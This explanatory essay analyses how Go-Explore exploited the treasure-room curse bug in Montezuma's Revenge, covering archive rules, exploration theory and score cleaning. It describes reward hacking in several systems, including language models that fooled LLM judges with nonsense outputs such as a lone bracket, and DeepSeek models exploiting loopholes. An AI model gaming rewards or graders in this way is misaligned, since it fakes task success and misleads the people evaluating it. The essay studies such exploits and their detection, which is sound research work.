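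Saved states also preserve whatever has happened in the game so far. If a lucky series of actions triggers a bug and the archive stores the result, every later attempt from that cell starts with the bug already triggered. A human player would have to trigger the bug again in each new game.

### When two moments count as the same place

The archive can't keep every state of the game, so it groups states into cells. The version without domain knowledge does this very crudely, by converting the screen to greyscale, shrinking it to 11 by 8 pixels, and rounding each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 8. States that produce the same image belong to the same cell.

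Each pixel of the tiny image averages a block of the original screen about 15 pixels wide and 26 high, so small differences disappear. Ecoffet and colleagues chose the image's size and number of shades by trying many combinations and keeping the best. The image has to be coarse enough to keep the archive small but detailed enough to distinguish situations that require different actions.

In the treasure room, Go-Explore's tiny image of the screen can miss whether the floor is about to give way or never will. If Joe stands in the same part of the room in both cases and the gems look much the same, the two images may be identical, and then the archive keeps only one of the two states.

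The version with domain knowledge ignores the general look of the screen. It defines a cell by:

- Joe's position, on a grid of squares 16 pixels wide and 16 high (measured after stretching the screen to twice its width)
- the room
- the level
- the rooms in which Joe found the keys he is holding.

The program reads these facts from the screen with simple hand-written rules. It finds Joe by looking for a shade of red that appears nowhere else, and it infers that he has changed rooms when his position jumps from one edge of the screen to the other. Any move out of the treasure room counts as a new level. The gems and the score don't affect which cell a state belongs to.

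### A trick that players had already recorded

The Atari Compendium describes the treasure room curse and credits it to the player Enrique Rodriguez. After entering the treasure room, the player keeps pushing against the right side, where the player's character, Joe, came in, until the music stops. The floor then no longer gives way. The player can collect as many treasures as they like, enough to roll the score over at a million points, but can never leave the room. Atarimania uses almost the same wording, so it is probably a copy and not an independent report.

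Ecoffet and colleagues cite the Compendium's list in their January 2019 Go-Explore paper, so players had recorded the curse before then. Nobody had given the program the instructions, so it found the bug on its own. The November 2018 announcement doesn't mention the bug.

The curse seems unlikely to be a deliberate rule, even though the Compendium lists it among "Easter eggs", a term that usually means features a programmer has hidden on purpose. The collapsing floor is the way to the next level, and a player who triggers the curse can never finish the game. Ecoffet and colleagues call the curse a bug. The emulator is also an unlikely cause, though the evidence is thinner. The Compendium mentions Stella in its entry on the unreachable exit but not in its entry on the curse, which suggests but does not prove that Rodriguez was playing on a real console.

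A fault in ALE can also keep Joe in the treasure room. According to *First return, then explore*, ALE, unlike the original game, stops an agent on its last life from advancing to the next level. Researchers discovered the fault with a later version of Go-Explore that trains a network during exploration. The network learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance, so it often reached the treasure room on its last life.

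The 2019 program ended the episode the first time Joe died, because sending him back to the room's entrance would have made it harder to track rooms. He therefore always reached the treasure room with all his spare lives, so this ALE fault can't explain what the program did there.

### How random actions could trigger it

Go-Explore could hold the joystick in one direction for several seconds because, at each decision, it had a 95% chance of repeating its previous action. On average it held an action for about 20 decisions, or one and a third seconds, and much longer holds were common. If it had picked each action independently from the 18 available, holding one direction for several seconds would have been practically impossible.

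Nobody has published how long the push must last, so take four seconds as an example. At 15 decisions a second, the program would have to make the same choice 60 times in a row. Once it has started to push right, the chance of repeating that action another 59 times is at least

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$$

or about one in 20. With independent choices it would be $(1/18)^{59}$, or about one in $10^{74}$.

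*First return, then explore* explains that the high repetition rate helps the program explore in a consistent direction. Crossing a room usually means holding the joystick one way for a while. The repetition also happens to help trigger a bug that requires pushing against a wall. The program still needed many attempts, because it had to reach the treasure room, choose the right direction and start pushing at the right time, but it had to succeed only once, as long as the archive stored the result.

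### Fifty-one runs out of 57

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge 100 times. Each run covered 1.2 billion game frames, or about 230 days of play, and took about 27 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores. The runs visited an average of 35 rooms. Fifty-seven of them solved the first level, and one also solved the second. In 51 of the 57, the highest-scoring trajectory (the full sequence of actions from the start of the game) used the treasure room curse.

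Go-Explore found the bug often. Exploiting it produced the best score in 89% of the runs that got far enough to complete a level, even though each run made its own random choices. The true rate of discovery may be higher, because the count covers only the best trajectory in each run. Any of the other six runs could have found the bug and then scored more by another route.

The count also excludes the 43 runs that never solved the first level. Some of them may have reached the treasure room, triggered the curse and never found the way out.

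The runs that solved the level finished it after 640 million frames on average, which left about 560 million for collecting gems. That is enough for 1.4 million more bursts of random actions at 400 frames each.

In all 57 runs, the agent also found a way to leave the treasure room, and Ecoffet and colleagues could take a bug-free trajectory from each run for the second phase. The archives of the 51 affected runs therefore contained both a route to the next level and a higher-scoring route that stayed in the treasure room.

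### From one gem to the next

Ecoffet and colleagues don't explain step by step why the program kept going back for more gems, so this account is an inference from their published rules.

Suppose Joe reaches a certain spot in the treasure room with 20,000 points, after the curse has taken effect, and the archive stores that state. Some time later the program restores it and takes 100 random actions. Joe happens to pick up a gem and then passes the same spot again. The tiny image looks the same, but the score is now 21,000, so the new, higher-scoring route replaces the old one.

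The next attempt from this cell starts with 21,000 points. If it picks up another gem, the stored score rises to 22,000, and after 30 more gems it reaches 52,000. The route gets longer each time, but the program compares lengths only when the scores are equal, so the longer route still replaces the old one. An attempt that finds no gem doesn't lower the stored score, because the archive keeps the better route it already had.

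In an ordinary room this process soon stops. Once Joe has taken the key or the jewel, the best route to each cell includes those points, and there are no more to collect. In the treasure room, the floor normally gives way, which also limits the points he can collect, but the curse removes that limit.

Replacing a route has a second effect. It resets the number of times the program has chosen that cell, and a low number makes the cell more likely to be chosen again. The appendix to the 2019 paper gives the exact rule. With the settings for *Montezuma's Revenge* without domain knowledge, and leaving out some tiny constants, a cell's selection score is

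$$1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{chosen}} + 0.001}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n_{\text{seen}} + 0.001}}$$

Here $n_{\text{chosen}}$ is how many times the program has started from the cell, and $n_{\text{seen}}$ is how many times it has passed through it. The probability of choosing a cell is its selection score divided by the total for the whole archive. Finding a better route to a cell resets its $n_{\text{chosen}}$ to zero but does not change its $n_{\text{seen}}$. The table tracks a hypothetical cell that the program has chosen 100 times and seen 10,000 times, with a newly discovered cell for comparison.

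| Cell | Times chosen | Times seen | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell, no recent improvement | 100 | 10,000 | 1.01 |
| Same cell, just after a gem improves its route | 0 | 10,000 | 4.17 |
| Same cell, after the program chooses it once more | 1 | 10,000 | 1.10 |
| Newly discovered cell | 0 | 1 | 4.46 |

Collecting a single gem makes the old cell about four times as likely to be chosen, almost as likely as a place the program has never explored from. Ecoffet and colleagues gave cells this boost because a cell covers many different states, and a new way of reaching it may open up possibilities that the old one didn't. For example, the program might arrive with an extra key. In the treasure room, a better route offers only a higher score and another chance at a gem.

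The boost disappears as soon as the program chooses the cell again, unless that attempt finds another gem. But one gem can restore the boost to several cells at once, because Joe carries the higher game score through every cell he passes afterwards. In an archive of 10,000 cells with an average selection score of 1.05, 50 treasure-room cells would receive about 0.5% of the program's attempts if none had improved lately, and about 2% if a gem had just restored the boost to all of them.

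The program therefore kept collecting treasure mainly because a higher score always replaces a lower one. The reset only sped up the collecting. If the program had chosen cells completely at random, it would still have accumulated gems, but more slowly. Even if only 0.5% of attempts started from the treasure room, that would be about 7,000 of the 1.4 million attempts left after an average run solved the first level.

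The selection rule also does not favour cells with high scores. The score is not in the formula and affects the choice only through the reset. Most of the program's attempts would still have started outside the treasure room.

The published scores are consistent with this slow, scattered collecting. The best trajectories averaged 57,439 points over all 100 runs. Even if the 43 unsuccessful runs had scored nothing, the other 57 could have averaged no more than about 100,800, roughly the value of 100 gems. A player who triggered the curse and kept collecting could score far more, but Go-Explore had to get each gem by taking random actions from whichever cell it happened to choose.

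The tiny image covers the whole screen, including the score display, so a change of digits might shift one pixel to the next shade of grey. The program would then treat the state as a new cell instead of an improvement to an old one. That would also lead to further attempts from that state, since new cells have the highest selection scores. The same run may have produced both new cells and improvements to old ones.

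### How the curse can block the way out

The curse can also make progress harder because the archive keeps only one state per cell. Before the program finds the bug, the treasure room cells hold ordinary states, from which Joe will soon fall into the next level. Joe can gather more gems in a cursed state, so it tends to replace an ordinary state when the two look alike and share a cell. Over time, more and more of the treasure room cells hold states from which Joe can't reach the next level.

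The program can still get out by starting from a cell in the previous room and walking in again. But if the archive already holds a higher-scoring cursed state for each spot Joe reaches, it won't save his progress. He would then have to enter the room and stay until the floor gave way, all within a single burst of 100 actions, or less than seven seconds.

Finding the curse doesn't affect routes that have already reached the next level. Each cell has its own complete list of actions, and the program doesn't update that list when it finds a better route to an earlier cell. An archive can therefore contain both a cursed trajectory and one that escaped. The order of discovery may matter a good deal, though, because a run that finds the curse before the exit could have trouble finding the exit at all. This is also an inference from the rules, and it might explain some of the 43 runs that never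 solved the first level.

### What changed when the program knew the level

Ecoffet and colleagues also ran the version with domain knowledge 50 times. Every run solved at least seven levels, and the average was 9.1. None of the highest-scoring trajectories used the bug, compared with 51 of 57 in the other version.

They explain the difference by the way this version chooses cells. It strongly prefers those in the highest level it has reached so far. In the 2019 paper, the program multiplies each cell's selection score by

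$$0.1^{\,\text{MaxLevel} - \text{Level}}$$

where MaxLevel is the highest level in the archive and Level is the cell's own. Once the program reaches level 2, every cell in level 1 loses nine-tenths of its weight, including those in the treasure room. When it reaches level 3 they keep a hundredth, and at level 10 a billionth. The program never rules out the old cells completely, so it can still improve its routes through earlier levels.

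The reduced weights left little opportunity for the bug. On average, the runs with domain knowledge solved level 1 after 58 million frames, level 2 after 104 million and level 3 after 173 million. The first treasure room therefore kept a tenth of its weight for about 46 million frames, then a hundredth for about 69 million, and less after that. Without domain knowledge, the program kept choosing treasure room cells at full weight for an average of 560 million frames after solving the level.

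Trajectories could also score many points by moving on to the next level. The runs with domain knowledge averaged 148,220 points in the exploration phase, or about 16,000 for each level they solved. A cursed trajectory would have had to collect about 16 extra gems to match each level that another trajectory completed.

*First return, then explore* kept the same level weighting in its 2021 journal version but changed what it multiplies:

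$$W_{\text{total}} = 0.1^{\,L-l}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}}+1}} + \frac{2-h}{10} + k\right)$$

$L$ is the highest level reached and $l$ is the level of the cell. $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of exploration bursts that have passed through the cell, and $h$ is the number of neighbouring cells to its left and right that are in the archive. The bonus $k$ is 1 if no other cell at the same location holds more keys, and 0 otherwise.

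Take a cell in the treasure room of level 1 when the program has reached level 3. Suppose that 99 bursts have passed through it, that both its neighbours are in the archive and that it earns the key bonus. Its weight is

$$0.1^{\,3-1} \times (0.1 + 0 + 1) = 0.011$$

A cell in level 3 that three bursts have passed through, with one neighbour missing and the same key bonus, has a weight of

$$0.1^{\,0} \times (0.5 + 0.1 + 1) = 1.6$$

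The program is about 145 times as likely to choose the second cell. The level weighting accounts for a factor of 100.

The preference for higher levels may not be the whole explanation, because the two versions in the 2019 paper differed in other ways. Ecoffet and colleagues tuned the settings for each version separately, and the best settings with domain knowledge gave no weight to how often the program had chosen or seen a cell. A new gem still replaced the stored route and reset the count, but the reset no longer made the cell more likely to be chosen. These runs therefore lacked the part of the process that sped up the collecting, even before the level weighting took effect.

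The definition of a cell also changed to include the level, so every room in level 2 counts as a new place, even if it looks just like a room in level 1. With the shrunken image alone, the two rooms would share a cell unless something on the screen looked different. *First return, then explore* reports that Go-Explore could still reach the end of level 3 with its default selection rule, which ignores the level, although it needed more frames. The weighting therefore helps but isn't essential for getting through the game. To test its effect on the bug directly, one could run the domain-knowledge version with and without the weighting, keep everything else the same, and count the cursed trajectories.

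The weighting also gives no protection in the highest level reached so far, because the cells in that level's treasure room keep their full weight until the program finds a way out. Until then, a cursed state can replace an ordinary one, just as in the other version.

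## Does stronger exploration lead to more exploits?

Stronger exploration makes an agent more likely to find an exploit, because the agent first has to reach a state where the flaw appears. But exploration alone doesn't make the agent use the exploit. For that, the exploit also has to raise the score the agent is trained to maximise.

### Reaching a flaw and preferring it

In Go-Explore, random actions first triggered the treasure room curse. The archive favored higher scores, so the curse then ended up in the best trajectories of 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level. An archive that kept the first route to each cell regardless of score could still have recorded the curse, but it would have been unlikely to fill up with gem-collecting routes.

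The agent with the reappearing key explored far less, because the demonstration that Salimans and Chen recorded replaced most of the exploration. The agent had to find only the last few steps to the key by itself, and maximising its score then led it to exploit the key. An agent that explores weakly can therefore also find an exploit its developers didn't expect, if something else, such as a demonstration, brings it close enough.

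Agents can find some flaws with very little exploration. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes an OpenAI agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Driving in a circle is much easier to stumble on than a route through a fortress of 24 rooms, so the second step mattered more here.

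Another of their cases depended more on exploration. Batra and colleagues searched for as many different ways of walking as possible for a simulated humanoid robot, regardless of how well each one scored at first. They also removed the rule that restarts a trial when the robot's torso drops too low. The search found a gait in which the robot fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly ever touching the floor. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time.

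### How likely is a search to find a flaw?

Suppose each attempt has the same chance $p$ of triggering a flaw, independently of the others. All $n$ attempts miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one discovery is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A run of Go-Explore without domain knowledge covered 1.2 billion game frames. At 400 frames per attempt, that makes about 3 million attempts. Take $p$ to be one in a million, an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one. Then

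$$P = 1-(1-0.000001)^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.95$$

A flaw that almost never shows up in a single attempt would turn up in 95 runs out of 100. A human tester making the same number of seven-second attempts would need more than seven months without a break. If $p$, the chance of triggering the flaw in one attempt, were ten times smaller, the flaw would turn up in 26 runs out of 100.

The real $p$ depends on where an attempt starts. An attempt from the start of the game has no chance of triggering the curse, because Joe can't cross the fortress in seven seconds. Once the archive holds a cell in or next to the treasure room, attempts from there have some chance. Go-Explore benefits both from making many attempts and from starting them in better places. If only 7,000 attempts in a run began close enough to trigger the curse, each would need a chance of about one in 2,300 to give the same 95%.

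The formula applies equally to things the experimenters want the agent to find, such as the way to the next level. A stronger search finds more of these and more exploits, and which ends up in the best trajectory depends on how many points each earns.

### When does one room pay more than the rest of the game?

Suppose the cursed treasure room yields one 1,000-point gem every 20 seconds, and everything else the agent could still reach is worth 100,000 points. (Both numbers are invented.) After $T$ seconds the room has paid $50T$ points, so it overtakes the rest of the game at

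$$T = \frac{100{,}000}{50} = 2{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 33 minutes. A larger prize elsewhere only postpones that moment. Over a long enough game, a steady income beats any finite sum.

A short enough time limit would make leaving the room the better choice. In a ten-minute game, for example, staying would earn only 30,000 points. The default limit in OpenAI Gym, a widely used toolkit for running such experiments, was 400,000 game frames, or about 1 hour and 51 minutes. An agent could earn roughly 333,000 points in the room in that time, so this limit wouldn't discourage it from staying.

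For a skilled player, though, the levels of *Montezuma's Revenge* keep coming. Ecoffet and colleagues report that a Go-Explore agent's best game earned 18,003,200 points in 28.7 hours of play, or 1,000 points about every six seconds. The curse would have to produce gems faster than that to beat such a skilled agent's normal play, and nobody has published how fast they appear. The curse is more useful to an agent that can't get much further by playing normally.

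Discounting has a less obvious effect. Suppose the agent can either stay for a gem every 20 seconds for ever, or leave and collect a single prize of 10,000 points one minute later. At 15 decisions a second, gems arrive every 300 decisions and the prize after 900. With discount factor $\gamma$, the two choices are worth

$$V_{\text{stay}} = 1000\,\frac{\gamma^{300}}{1-\gamma^{300}} \qquad V_{\text{leave}} = 10{,}000\,\gamma^{900}$$

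| Discount factor | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 52 | 1 | Stay |
| 0.999 | 2,857 | 4,064 | Leave |
| 0.9999 | 32,834 | 9,139 | Stay |
| 1 (no discounting) | Unlimited | 10,000 | Stay |

Any discounting makes the value of an endless supply of gems finite, but it doesn't always make leaving the better choice. At a discount factor of 0.99, a prize one minute away is worth almost nothing, so the agent does better to take the next gem. At 0.9999, the agent counts so many future gems that they outweigh the prize. Only the middle setting favours leaving, and other numbers could change the pattern. Go-Explore's exploration phase doesn't discount at all, because its archive compares total scores.

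### Agents that seldom reached the treasure room

Before Go-Explore, researchers usually dealt with sparse rewards by giving the agent a bonus for novelty. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used two neural networks to calculate the bonus. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens.

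Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms but only occasionally completed the level. They attribute this to the level having only four keys for its six doors. Getting into the treasure room takes two keys, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut, but it rarely passed up the immediate points for opening them.

Burda and colleagues describe no treasure room exploit, but their agent had few chances to find one. Ecoffet and colleagues say 10% of its runs solved level 1. If an agent triggered the curse on one visit in 100 (again an invented figure), it would get through ten visits without triggering it 90% of the time. The absence of exploits is therefore weak evidence of what such an agent would do with regular access to the room. A fair comparison with Go-Explore would count only runs that reached the room and allow for how long each one had left to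 search.

Better information about the game might not have provided that access. *First return, then explore* cites an earlier agent that received a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. That agent used the same domain knowledge as Go-Explore but scored only 12,240 points.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and suggested that such moments might be rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the exploration bonus high.

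The skull and the bridges work as the programmer intended, so the dance doesn't exploit a bug. It earns no points, but it may earn the bonus that the experimenters added to encourage exploration, which also rewards loitering in risky places. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in a reward from flaws in an environment. The dance is an example of a reward flaw, unlike the treasure room curse, which is a flaw in the environment.

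A novelty bonus can also go wrong in simpler ways. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that Peter Whidden trained on Pokémon Red with a bonus for screens unlike any it had stored. The agent left the first building but stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring screens to differ more before they earned the bonus.

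In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues saw the same problem in a comparison agent whose bonus depended on failing to predict the next screen. The agent went back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would carry Joe across the boundary, so the bonus never ran out. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for the random-network version. In these cases the agent was rewarded for exploring, which gave it one more reward to exploit. Go-Explore avoids this particular problem because its random actions earn no bonus.

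The same experiments partly test what exploration does without score maximisation, because some agents were rewarded only with the novelty bonus, not with game points. One run still found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs in the best setting reached 6,700 points at some stage, though their scores were not consistently high. Burda and colleagues explain that once picking up an object becomes repetitive, the agent has no incentive to keep doing it. By that logic, such an agent might well trigger the curse, but it would get very little reward for collecting the hundredth gem.

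### Searching for bugs on purpose

Game developers want to find flaws before players do, and Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a program like theirs has commercial value as a debugging tool. They also suggest using it to search for simulated catastrophes, such as a robot damaging itself, so that developers can train robots to act more carefully.

Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, put the debugging idea into practice. They wanted to know which parts of a game map a player can get to, including parts that should be off limits. Their version of Go-Explore:

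- stores positions on the map instead of shrunken screens
- restarts from stored positions that agents have rarely visited, or that lie near places they haven't reached yet
- takes random actions for 128 steps before choosing again.

Sixteen agents explored the same map at once and shared one store of positions. The testers compared those positions with the navigation mesh, the game's own record of where its computer-controlled characters can walk. A position more than 3 metres from the mesh suggests that players can get somewhere they shouldn't. If no agent reaches a part of the mesh, an obstacle may be in the way.

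Lu and colleagues tried this on three maps built in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine, and repeated each experiment four times. They planted two bugs on the smallest map, which was about 100 metres across. One let a player get on top of the outer wall and fall off the map, and the other let a player walk into a solid block. The search consistently found both in runs of about half an hour. It also covered a city map 1.5 kilometres across in ten hours on one machine, and found places where agents could escape the intended area.

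Agents using plain random exploration or the random-network bonus made little progress on the two larger maps. When the agents with the bonus could also restart from stored positions, they progressed faster at first than agents acting at random but had made less progress by the end.

This search had no score to maximise. It kept positions because they were new, so it listed bugs for the developer to check and never returned to them for reward. Comparing positions with a map would miss the treasure room curse, because a player under the curse stands on an ordinary floor in an ordinary room. Catching it would take a different check, such as an alarm when a player stays in the treasure room too long.

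Testers can also keep the score and reward variety alongside it. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) looks for ways to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL 26. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run again and again, kept arriving at the same two tricks, a snapshot and a backhand shot, each from much the same spot. Two experiments with a search that steers away from strategies it has already found produced both tricks and eight more. Maximising the score was enough to find an exploit, but finding most of them took exploration. (Not all ten are necessarily exploits, since a tester still has to decide which ones are unwanted.)

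### What recent experiments have measured

The closest recent test of the two-step division comes from language models. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using a second model's verdict on its answers as the only reward. Some judge models accept nonsense, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

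For each of 14 such tricks, they measured before training how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two to get the trick's "exposure". With 256 answers in each training step, a trick that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time would earn about

$$256 \times 0.04 \times 0.6 \approx 6$$

rewards per step.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the trick that the model produced most often came first in only two. To be exploited, a trick had to be both produced and accepted often enough.

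Lyu and colleagues also varied the model's exposure to the tricks directly, by mixing them into its earlier training. None of the three runs without this preparation produced an exploit, while all three matching runs with it did. More preparation seemed to lead to more exploits, although the trend fell just short of statistical significance. In some runs a second trick later replaced the first, and in every case the judge accepted the second trick more often. Exposure determined which trick the model exploited first, but the reward for each trick helped determine which one lasted.

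Every exploit appeared on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and a successful trick stood out more. The treasure room may be similar, since gems are worth most to an agent that can't earn much elsewhere. But the experiment used one small model and tricks that the researchers planted. Planting a trick makes the model produce it more often without making it search more widely, so the experiment is a better test of the effect of discovery than of the effect of exploration.

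Other evidence concerns reinforcement learning in general. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related language models on identical tool-use tasks: DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, V3 exploited a loophole in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both models faced the same loopholes, so a stronger preference for reward is a plausible explanation. But reinforcement learning also changes what a model tries, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. *EvalSafetyGap* also cautions against generalizing from one family of models.

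More exploration can also lead an agent away from an exploit. *SAGE* (2025) describes agents that rewrite search queries to get better results. They learned to return the original query unchanged, which scored well enough that they stopped trying anything else. *SAGE* fixed this by penalising exact copies and prompting the agents to try alternatives. *First return, then explore* similarly argues that Go-Explore's thorough exploration helps an agent avoid rewards that lead into a dead end.

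However, the penalty in *SAGE* both encouraged exploration and reduced the reward for copying. Exploration alone would get an agent out of an exploit only if it led to something more rewarding. An agent in the treasure room with no time limit and no way to master the later levels may have nothing more rewarding to find.

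## Can the published scores be trusted?

Uber trained neural networks to repeat the routes its search had found, then compared the networks' scores with other researchers' results. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the best route relied on the treasure room curse, so Uber had to remove such routes before training. Its rule for removing them has a gap, but there is little sign in the final scores that the networks used the bug. How much the scores mean also depends on faults in ALE and on the conditions of each test, which changed some averages severalfold.

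### Removing the cursed routes

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the rule in an appendix to their 2019 paper. For each run without domain knowledge, they kept only the trajectories at the highest level that any trajectory in that run's archive had reached, then took the one with the highest score. A player under the curse can never leave the treasure room, so a trajectory that has reached level 2 can't have triggered the curse in level 1.

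Here is how the rule treats a small archive with invented scores, in which the highest level is 2.

| Trajectory | Where it ends | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level 1, treasure room, under the curse | 61,000 | Discarded |
| B | Level 1, ordinary room | 14,000 | Discarded |
| C | Level 2, a few rooms in | 22,000 | Kept |
| D | Level 2, close to the treasure room | 29,000 | Kept and used for training |

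The rule makes the network learn from trajectory D instead of A, a cursed game that would otherwise have been chosen. The rule also excludes B, a legitimate game, but B would not have been chosen anyway.

The archive could also contain a trajectory E that left level 1 normally, reached the treasure room of level 2, triggered the curse there and collected gems until it had 75,000 points. The highest level in the archive would still be 2, so the rule would keep E, and E would beat D. The rule guarantees that a trajectory is clean only in the levels it has completed, not in the level it is still playing.

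This is a conclusion from the published description, not a reported failure. Ecoffet and colleagues mention no case like E. But their figures suggest that the search often came close to a position where one could arise. Their 100 runs visited 35 rooms on average. The 43 runs that never solved level 1 can't have seen more than its 24 rooms, so the other 57 must have averaged at least

$$\frac{100 \times 35 - 43 \times 24}{57} \approx 43$$

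rooms each. That is at least 19 rooms beyond level 1, almost all of them in level 2, because only one run got any further. Many runs had therefore explored much of the second level without completing it. Whether any of them entered its treasure room is a separate matter, since that takes two keys.

The rule would do nothing for a run that never got past level 1, because every trajectory in that run's archive, including any cursed ones, is in the highest level reached. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided this problem by taking demonstrations only from the 57 successful runs.

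They also avoided the gap in the version with domain knowledge, apparently without needing to. None of its best trajectories used the bug, so they didn't apply the rule. Instead they chose trajectories that had solved level 3 and cut each one off exactly where it did so. A trajectory that stops on leaving the third treasure room can't contain the curse in any of the three levels. Cutting the other version's trajectories at their last exit from a treasure room would have given the same guarantee, but the demonstrations would have been shorter and had lower scores.

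### Knowledge that the search did not have

The rule depends on the level number, one of the facts withheld from both the search and the trained network in the version without domain knowledge. The experimenters used the level number afterwards to decide which of the search's results the network would learn from.

This is a smaller departure than it may sound, because the search had already reached level 2 by itself and the rule only picked among finished routes. The rule probably also lowered the final scores, since the discarded routes were worth more points. But "without domain knowledge" describes how the program explored and what the network saw, not the whole procedure.

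A harder problem is that somebody had to notice the curse before writing a rule against it. The rule targets only that bug, and it works because the bug stops the player from advancing. It would miss an exploit that let Joe collect extra points and then move on. Garmulewicz and colleagues, whose agent also found a scoring bug, instead left the affected games out when averaging the scores. That method can catch an exploit wherever the agent learned it, but someone still has to recognise the exploit first.

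Removing cursed demonstrations also leaves the bug in the game. Uber trained its networks with the backward algorithm, which rewards a network for scoring points, not for copying the demonstration, so a network could in principle have discovered the curse on its own. The final scores are the best available evidence of whether any did.

### The scores after cleaning

Ecoffet and colleagues first tried training each network on a single demonstration, but this worked in only 40% of their attempts with trajectories that solved level 1. They then randomly divided the cleaned trajectories into five groups of ten, with seven left over, and trained one network on each group, and all five attempts succeeded. During training and testing, they used sticky actions and a random number of "do nothing" actions at the start.

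The researchers also avoided a common cause of inflated scores. Training saved many versions of each network, and the version that scores best in a noisy test is partly lucky. So they picked the best version, tested it again, and published only the second set of scores.

The five networks without domain knowledge averaged 43,763 points. All five solved level 1, with a 99.8% success rate, and one also solved level 2 every time. The five with domain knowledge averaged 666,474 points and 49.7 levels, although their demonstrations stopped at the end of level 3.

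*First return, then explore*, the 2021 journal paper, reports scores of 43,791 without domain knowledge and over 1.7 million with it (1,731,645 in the preprint). The researchers tested each selected network on 1,000 new games.

These averages probably don't come from the curse. A network that had learned to stay in the treasure room and picked up just one gem a minute would have earned about 100,000 points there within the time limit of 1 hour and 51 minutes. The average without domain knowledge was less than half of that, and its 95% confidence interval ran only from 36,718 to 50,196.

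The scores of the networks with domain knowledge can also be checked against the number of levels they solved. Their average score divided by their average number of levels is about 13,400 points per level. The demonstrations scored between 35,200 and 51,900 over three levels, or roughly 11,700 to 17,300 per level. A network that had spent a long time collecting gems in one treasure room would have scored far more per level.

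The same check is less useful for the networks without domain knowledge. Most of them finished in the second level, and points per level vary too much when a player completes only one or two levels. For example, Salimans and Chen recorded a demonstration that reached 71,500 points without solving level 3.

The way researchers chose demonstrations in the 2021 work may have kept out the curse by accident. According to *First return, then explore*, they considered only trajectories that had reached the end of an episode, and took the shortest of those with the highest score. They required a finished episode because in games with negative rewards, the best-scoring route might be to do nothing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this requirement meant that a cursed route could qualify only if Joe lost all his lives in the treasure room or the game reached its time limit.

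The search's scores fit this explanation. Without domain knowledge, the search averaged 24,758 points in the later work, down from 57,439 in 2019, even though the later runs were longer. Other parts of the method also changed, including how the program grouped screens into cells, so the missing gems may not account for the whole difference.

The trained networks scored 77% more than the average route found by the search. *First return, then explore* gives two reasons for such gains: the backward algorithm is better at picking up small extra rewards, and each network could follow the best of its ten demonstrations. Training also left little time for gem collecting, because an episode that began from a demonstration lasted only as long as the rest of that demonstration, plus a few extra frames.

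### The 18-million-point game

The highest score in the 2019 paper, 18,003,200, comes from a single game. Ecoffet and colleagues had removed the time limit, and the game lasted 28.7 hours. That score isn't comparable with the average of 666,474, which comes from many games played within the limit.

However, the curse is very unlikely to have contributed much to this score. The agent solved 1,441 levels, averaging about 12,500 points and 72 seconds per level. It left the treasure room each time, so it must have been free of the curse in all of those rooms. It could have triggered the bug only in the level where it died.

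*First return, then explore* reports that the time limit, not the agents' skill, held their average score down to 1.7 million. Without the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play. Once an agent can repeat the third level almost indefinitely, its score mostly measures how long the experimenters let it run.

### What happens at one million points

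The score display resets to zero at a million. The Atari Compendium's entry on the curse says a player can make this happen with enough treasure. A person watching knows that the counter has restarted, but ALE calculates each reward by subtracting the old score from the new one, so the reset produces a large negative reward.

Suppose the display shows 999,400 and Joe picks up a gem worth 1,000 points. The true score is now 1,000,400, but the display shows 400, so the reward is

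$$r_t = 400 - 999{,}400 = -999{,}000$$

instead of 1,000. The error is exactly one million points, and it happens every time the counter rolls over. The rewards of a whole game still add up to the number on the display, so ALE can never report a total of a million or more. It would record the game of 18,003,200 points as 3,200.

*First return, then explore* reports the score rollover in a section on problems with ALE, and its researchers patched their copy so that agents could score more than a million points. Uber must have corrected for the rollover earlier, because its 2018 announcement included scores above two million.

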